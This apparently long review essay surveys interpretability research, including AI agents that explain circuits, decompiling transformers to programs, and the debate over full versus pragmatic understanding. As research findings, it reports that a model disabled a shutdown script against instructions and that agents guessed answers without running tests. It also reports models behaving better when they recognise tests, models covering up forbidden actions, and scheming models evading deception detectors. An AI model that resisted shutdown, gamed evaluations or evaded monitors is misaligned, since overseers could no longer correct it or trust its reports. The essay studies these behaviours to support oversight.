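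It's not clear how much agents gain from running their own experiments. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that descriptions of neurons in three open models improved when agents revised them in response to the neurons' activations. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, however, an agent that could steer the model and test hypotheses only matched a simpler tool, which prompts a language model to write a description from a set of activating texts. Human experts scored below both. They may have been worse at the task, but the scores measure how well a description predicts activations, not how readable it is, and some of the simpler tool's descriptions were technically correct but unreadable.

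### How often are agents right?

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow given programs, so they knew the roles of 163 components. Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
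| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because 72 of the 163 components belonged to one of the five types, so an agent that always named that type would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, on which the best agents got a little over half the available marks.

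The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but their tests were weaker. For a circuit that detects spam keywords, one agent proposed that an MLP combined information from earlier words, then designed an experiment that didn't test that part of the claim. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but about half its code failed, often because it confused array dimensions or misused a library. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans were less sound. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, though they won't necessarily design better experiments.

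An agent can also give the right answer without testing anything. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It described 77% of the tasks correctly, the same as HyVE with the same model, although its descriptions of individual components were worse. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four cases, it never loaded the network and guessed the task from the examples. A grader who saw only the final task description could not have told a tested explanation from a guess.

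Results on artificial circuits may also be a poor guide to results on real ones. Khan and colleagues had three of the models describe the ten components of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right. Gemini got only one right, although it had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits. It often assumed that a component mattered if its activity was correlated with the answer.

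In all these tests, people supplied the circuit. *MechRL* (2026) addresses the earlier step of finding it. It trained one program on twelve behaviours to remove unnecessary connections, and the program then found faithful circuits for behaviours not included in its training. ACDC searches from scratch for each behaviour, so this approach could make circuits easier to find, but someone still has to explain what their components do.

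### Did the agent work it out or remember it?

Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object task because models may have memorised the published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, whose explanations of six published circuits were broadly similar to those of human experts. When the researchers asked the same model directly about the indirect-object circuit, it could list the components from memory, although it had never mentioned recognising the task while working on it.

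To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled values. Its accuracy dropped substantially once shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because memory was helping or because the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

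The agent's disagreements with experts were sometimes informative. Other researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that behavior. In a follow-up on 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. A test that used the published label as the answer key would have counted the agent's doubt as an error.

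"Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents" also proposes a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers used this to score how well an agent or an expert had grouped a circuit's heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The experts beat the agent's average on all five circuits tested, but the agent's best attempt beat the experts on three. The test could help researchers choose among an agent's attempts, though it checks only the grouping, not the description of what each group does.

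### Programs extracted from the weights

Another approach derives the explanation from the weights without using a language model to propose one. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns a trained transformer into a program in a version of the language RASP. This is the reverse of what the compiler Tracr does, which is to turn RASP programs into transformers.

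The program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Attention becomes a comparison between variables. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $s$ is

$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s),$$

where $v_q$ and $v_k$ are the variables it compares and $A$ is a matrix computed from the model's weights. If both variables represent tokens and $A$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is 1 when the tokens match and 0 when they don't. The program can then state the rule as `k == q`. If the variables represent positions and the ones are shifted by one place, the rule becomes `k == q-1`, which means "attend to the previous position". An induction head needs both kinds of comparison, one after the other.

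Huang and colleagues proved that they can translate a transformer like GPT-2 into a program with exactly the same outputs if a linear operation can replace its normalisation steps. At first the program is far too long to read, because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. They therefore remove parts that have little effect on the output and replace learned matrices with simple rules where they can. They count the simplified program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same predictions as the model at every position that matters for the task.

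They tried this on small transformers trained on tasks such as copying text and matching brackets. The method often produced a short program for networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in their training, but it did not succeed on networks that failed on longer inputs. One program for a majority task computes the share of each token, so "a b a" gives two thirds for "a" and one third for "b".

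Huang and colleagues take these failures as a sign that such networks use more tangled mechanisms. They may be right, but some failures may come from the translation, since their assumption about normalisation tends to hold better for the networks that generalise. The successes are better verified than most descriptions written by agents, because each program comes from the model's weights and has to reproduce the model's answers. But a program may differ from the model on up to a tenth of inputs, and the researchers tested the method only on small networks and formal tasks.

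### Can agents do the checking?

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built agents that check interpretability research by reading the report, rerunning the code and testing whether the findings extend to new data or models. They applied the system to 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project to work through the same checklists.

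The system caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 more that they had missed. In one project, an AI agent had evaluated a circuit on only some of the examples and reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. In another, the code meant to validate answers only checked whether they appeared on a list. Overall agreement with the experts exceeded 80% when the system could run the code, but fell to about 45% when it couldn't.

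The human check was fairly light, since the experts were three of the study's own authors and only one of them examined each project. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but this is weak evidence about how many published circuits are wrong, because some failures were only missing packages or similar faults and most of the projects were AI-generated. And if a project's code runs perfectly but its authors misread the result, as may have happened with the car circuit, rerunning the code will not reveal the mistake.

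Agents seem better suited to problems where a benchmark can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and they worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against. Explanations of circuits in ordinary language models have no comparable benchmark, because faithfulness scores don't establish what the parts compute.

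Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* predicts that researchers will soon be able to predictably make models more interpretable by using more computing power, with agents likely to play a major role. This already looks plausible for descriptions of neurons and attention heads. Verified explanations will probably remain scarcer, because agents are weakest at designing and running experiments that could disprove an explanation, and graders who see only the final answer can't penalise agents for skipping those experiments. Agents can still do much of the work of rerunning code, which few people have a reason to do. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers use agents as assistants, accept an explanation only if it passes a causal test, and keep failed experiments visible for people to review.

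## Should researchers invest in more detailed case studies?

In December 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published conflicting advice within days of each other. The DeepMind team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted the field to try harder. A year later, Anthropic's team announced that its priorities had changed too. The debate mixes three questions that can have different answers: whether a theory of neural networks needs more case studies, whether AI safety needs them, and whether researchers should be doing them now.

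### The argument for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives two main reasons for trying to understand networks fully. One is that different explanations can predict the same behaviour. A scheming model, which hides its real aims until it can act on them, may pass the same tests as a safe one. Gao compares testing from the outside to debugging a program by having it print messages, where each run reveals only a little and the resulting picture may be misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals several false assumptions at once.

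The other reason is that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Otherwise, Gao thinks, they are like someone who fixes broken software by toggling settings until it runs.

The studies of circuits only partly support this second argument. Induction heads were also found in larger models, but they contributed little to few-shot learning there, and networks with different attention mechanisms learned different ways to add. Understanding one model suggests what to look for in the next, but researchers still have to check whether the next model works the same way.

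Gao also thinks that the field can measure its progress. One test replaces a feature's activations with predictions based on its written explanation, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another applies causal scrubbing to a whole circuit. Every existing technique scored zero on the strictest tests available in December 2025, so researchers used weaker ones. Gao defines progress as passing increasingly strict tests. But a researcher who meets a stricter standard may end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, so Gao wants the field to value rigour much more highly. The neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested by simulation in November 2026 are a small step in this direction.

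Critics doubt that full understanding is attainable. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that a model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Even fully answering one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. This is hard in practice because some attention heads take over when others fail, and some work against the model's answer. Gao could settle for answers that are only more reliable than those from other methods, but the commenter saw little reason to call that ambitious.

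Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether each small region of the data might have a good explanation even if no good explanation covers all of it. The indirect-object circuit is a mild example, since GPT-2 small handles the two orders of the names somewhat differently.

Gao plans to start with an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which could reveal recurring patterns that would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. The Alignment Research Center has similarly called for understanding slightly complex models first. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the risk.

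### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had once wanted at least 20 well-understood circuits. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), however, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that the field's useful results had come from partial understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. They thought too many researchers were doing ambitious work relative to its value, but did not say that it should stop.

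Sparse autoencoders had much to do with this change of mind. The team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to make any activation readable. It found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error meant. This is a problem for Gao's argument too, because researchers can improve a measure for months without learning whether they understand more.

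The DeepMind team learned more from practical tests. If an autoencoder's features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should handle unfamiliar data better, but these classifiers generally did not. Autoencoders also performed poorly at unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. They were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

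The team's main example of success used a much simpler technique. Anthropic's usual safety tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved especially well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector (a direction in the model's activations) that represented awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders were no better at suppressing this awareness.

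The result shows that an incomplete account of a model can expose a real problem with a safety test. But subtracting a vector can have side effects, so the 8% is not a clean estimate of how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real. Researchers would need a closer study to find out what else subtracting the vector changes.

The disappointing results are also evidence against sparse autoencoders more than against case studies. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because of the superposition hypothesis, and they might have been more cautious if they had more closely checked the hypothesis's first example, the car circuit.

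### Proxy tasks

As an alternative, the DeepMind team recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that they can attempt on current models. Success on the proxy should convince them that they have come closer to the goal. For example, if the goal is to find out whether a model is scheming, one proxy is an exercise in which some researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and others try to discover it.

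A proxy task can also be a prediction that might fail, such as how a model will behave if an explanation of it is right. The explanations of the curve detectors and the indirect-object circuit both passed tests of this kind. The proposal therefore allows case studies but discourages some of them. The team holds work on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because these models' quirks may not carry over to frontier models. It also suggests that researchers pause after a set period, often two weeks, to decide whether to continue. The curve-detector study took months. It might have passed such a check because the researchers kept finding things, but someone under pressure to show a practical use might have stopped.

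The team also advises trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and was told that requesting the next one would cause it to be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the model.

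A proxy can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team recommends continually looking for ways the proxy could fail and replacing it when it does. This works best if somebody knows what the detector responds to.

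A commenter on Gao's essay argued that if developers select or train models to avoid being flagged by a deception detector, they may get models that deceive in ways the detector misses. The commenter thinks this limits what pragmatic methods can achieve. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the deception, and it may be harder to evade, though nobody has shown this for a complete explanation of a large model.

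Others object that researchers can't plan important discoveries around their expected usefulness. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and thinks Lindsey's team does this unusually well. Lindsey's team often explores an odd behaviour until it understands it, and uses a practical task mainly at the end to check the result. The work on Claude's awareness of tests, the pragmatists' best example, came from a team that works this way.

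### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models at other levels of abstraction, which could mean describing what a model believes about its situation without listing the features involved.

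One of Lindsey's reasons is that monitoring a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read a model's activations.

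Another reason is that AI systems have begun to cause incidents that need explaining. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey points out that an investigation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision, both of which concern what happened inside the model.

The first of these reasons also supports Gao, who warned that many pragmatic methods would eventually break. The shutdown experiment was easy because Gemini's written reasoning included the considerations that confused it. A model that does more of its reasoning internally would be harder to investigate this way. Anthropic's response is to study the model's internals, but only as far as the problem requires. Both reasons concern what is urgent, so they would apply even if full understanding were achievable.

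### Too complex to explain?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field's whole aim is misguided, because large networks are complex systems whose behaviour people usually can't reduce to a simple account of the parts. A meteorologist can forecast a storm from temperature and pressure without following individual molecules. They recommend starting at a higher level, with the patterns of activity that represent a concept across many neurons. They also point to a series of interpretability methods that raised high hopes and then disappointed.

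In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Biologists face a harder problem and have not given up. Potts concludes that if current explanations are inadequate, researchers should look for better ones.

Researchers have better access to a network than biologists have to a cell, since they can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly. But nobody has fully explained the 432-parameter network, so this access may not be enough. Still, the objection is much stronger against a complete explanation of a model than against an explanation of one behaviour. Case studies also don't have to stay at the level of single neurons. Anthropic's study of line breaks described a curve that many features share, and the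 experiments confirmed it.

Stephen Casper, who also contributed to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, made a more practical complaint in a 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. Casper criticised researchers for hand-picking toy problems with simple solutions and then judging their explanations largely by intuition. Success on such problems is weak evidence that a method would help an engineer find an unexpected fault in a real system.

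Casper set two challenges, one with a small image classifier and one with a small transformer. In each, researchers had to work out the rule that Casper had used to label the training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within a few months. Because Casper chose the problems, this is a fair answer to the criticism that researchers can only explain problems they choose themselves, but both networks were tiny and each had a definite rule to find. Potts shares part of Casper's concern, and wants researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of hoping that others will find a use for methods developed on toy problems.

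### What have close studies led to?

Potts rejects the claim that interpretability has not improved AI systems, and lists several cases in which it did. In one of the oldest, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what the layers of an image classifier respond to. They found that the first layer of AlexNet missed patterns of medium fineness and sampled the image too coarsely. They made the network more accurate by using smaller filters and placing them closer together.

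Research on induction heads led to improvements in state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. These models keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of accessing every earlier token, so they need less computation on long texts. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested such models on artificial tasks based on the induction pattern, and found that they did poorly at recalling which token had followed an earlier one. The researchers then designed a layer that could store tokens and compare them with later ones. On ordinary text, the new model's perplexity came within 0.4 of a transformer's. The researchers borrowed the task rather than the details of the two-head circuit, but the study of that circuit had drawn attention to the task.

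Potts also cites work on vision transformers, which process images. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that these models stored information about the whole image in a few unimportant background patches. Giving the models extra tokens for storing this information removed the unusual activity in those patches and improved performance on some tasks.

Most of these studies examined a pattern in a network's activity and were far from verifying a circuit. Potts counts even informal analysis as interpretability. The list is therefore good evidence that looking inside networks is useful, but weaker evidence that researchers need to work out every step of a mechanism.

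The best-known failure involves factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the output of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject was the most effective way to recover the answer.

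The researchers concluded that these MLPs store facts, and edited one of them. Let $W$ be the matrix that converts the MLP's neurons into its output, $k_*$ the neurons' activations for the subject, and $v_*$ an output that makes the model give a new answer. The edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying this by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the subject now produces the new answer. The matrix $C$ records how the neurons' activations vary together on ordinary text, and helps limit the effect on other subjects. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

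Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. They found almost no relation between the size of the tracing effect and the success of editing, and could often change a fact by editing a layer that tracing had not picked out. A likely reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a change in one layer can override information from another. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact in the edited layer.

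Causal tracing finds a location without explaining what happens there. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues used earlier studies of how models recall facts to identify the components that look them up. Edits to these components held up better than edits guided by tracing alone when the researchers rephrased the question, and they were harder to undo with further training. So at least part of the failure of tracing-guided edits came from stopping the investigation too early.

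There are fewer examples in safety. Potts wrote in August 2025 that there was still no success story to point to. GPT-4o had recently become extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them too readily. As far as is publicly known, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using a circuit. Potts would rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing to assess a model's risks in the near term, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail. The work on Claude's awareness of being tested, which appeared later that year, comes closer to the success Potts wanted, although it didn't require a circuit either.

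### Theory, safety and timing

The DeepMind team's arguments mostly don't address theory, because the team's goal is for powerful AI to turn out well. A monitor can work even if nobody knows whether superposition explains messy neurons, but a theory of networks needs to be tested against detailed cases that could contradict it. Potts considers such theories urgent, and compares people who doubt the need for them to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics. More studies of tidy behaviours in small models would do less to test these theories.

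Whether safety research needs detailed case studies depends on the question. Researchers can learn that Claude behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested without explaining the whole network. But to rule out scheming, they would need to know that the unexplained part contains nothing important, and no current case study of a large model comes close to showing that.

Investigating an incident is a kind of case study. Researchers take one model and one episode, propose a cause, and can test it by changing the model's activations or its instructions. Anthropic's new priorities therefore redirect close study towards incidents that people need to understand, and researchers can stop once they have an answer. They may stop at a plausible answer, as readers of causal tracing did. Researchers could help prevent this by using the tests that exposed mistakes in earlier circuits, including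 checks on whether an intervention would have the same effect if the explanation were false.

Timing is the hardest question, because it depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. The DeepMind team cites short timelines as a reason to work on today's problems. One defender of ambitious work replies that an approach is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, even if its current results look limited. AI agents may shorten those ten years. Cammarata wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly, with agents running experiments at scale. If his account of neurons is right, each study will also be easier than researchers used to think.

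The case for more investment also depends on how many people already do this work. *Reverse engineering*, part of a review of AI safety research in 2025, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked on reverse-engineering full time. The DeepMind team thought an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere, partly because so many already preferred basic science. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic's team has also shifted away from basic science.

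Companies are still interested in interpretability. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But a company has more reason to pay for new findings about its own models than to pay another team to recheck an old circuit.
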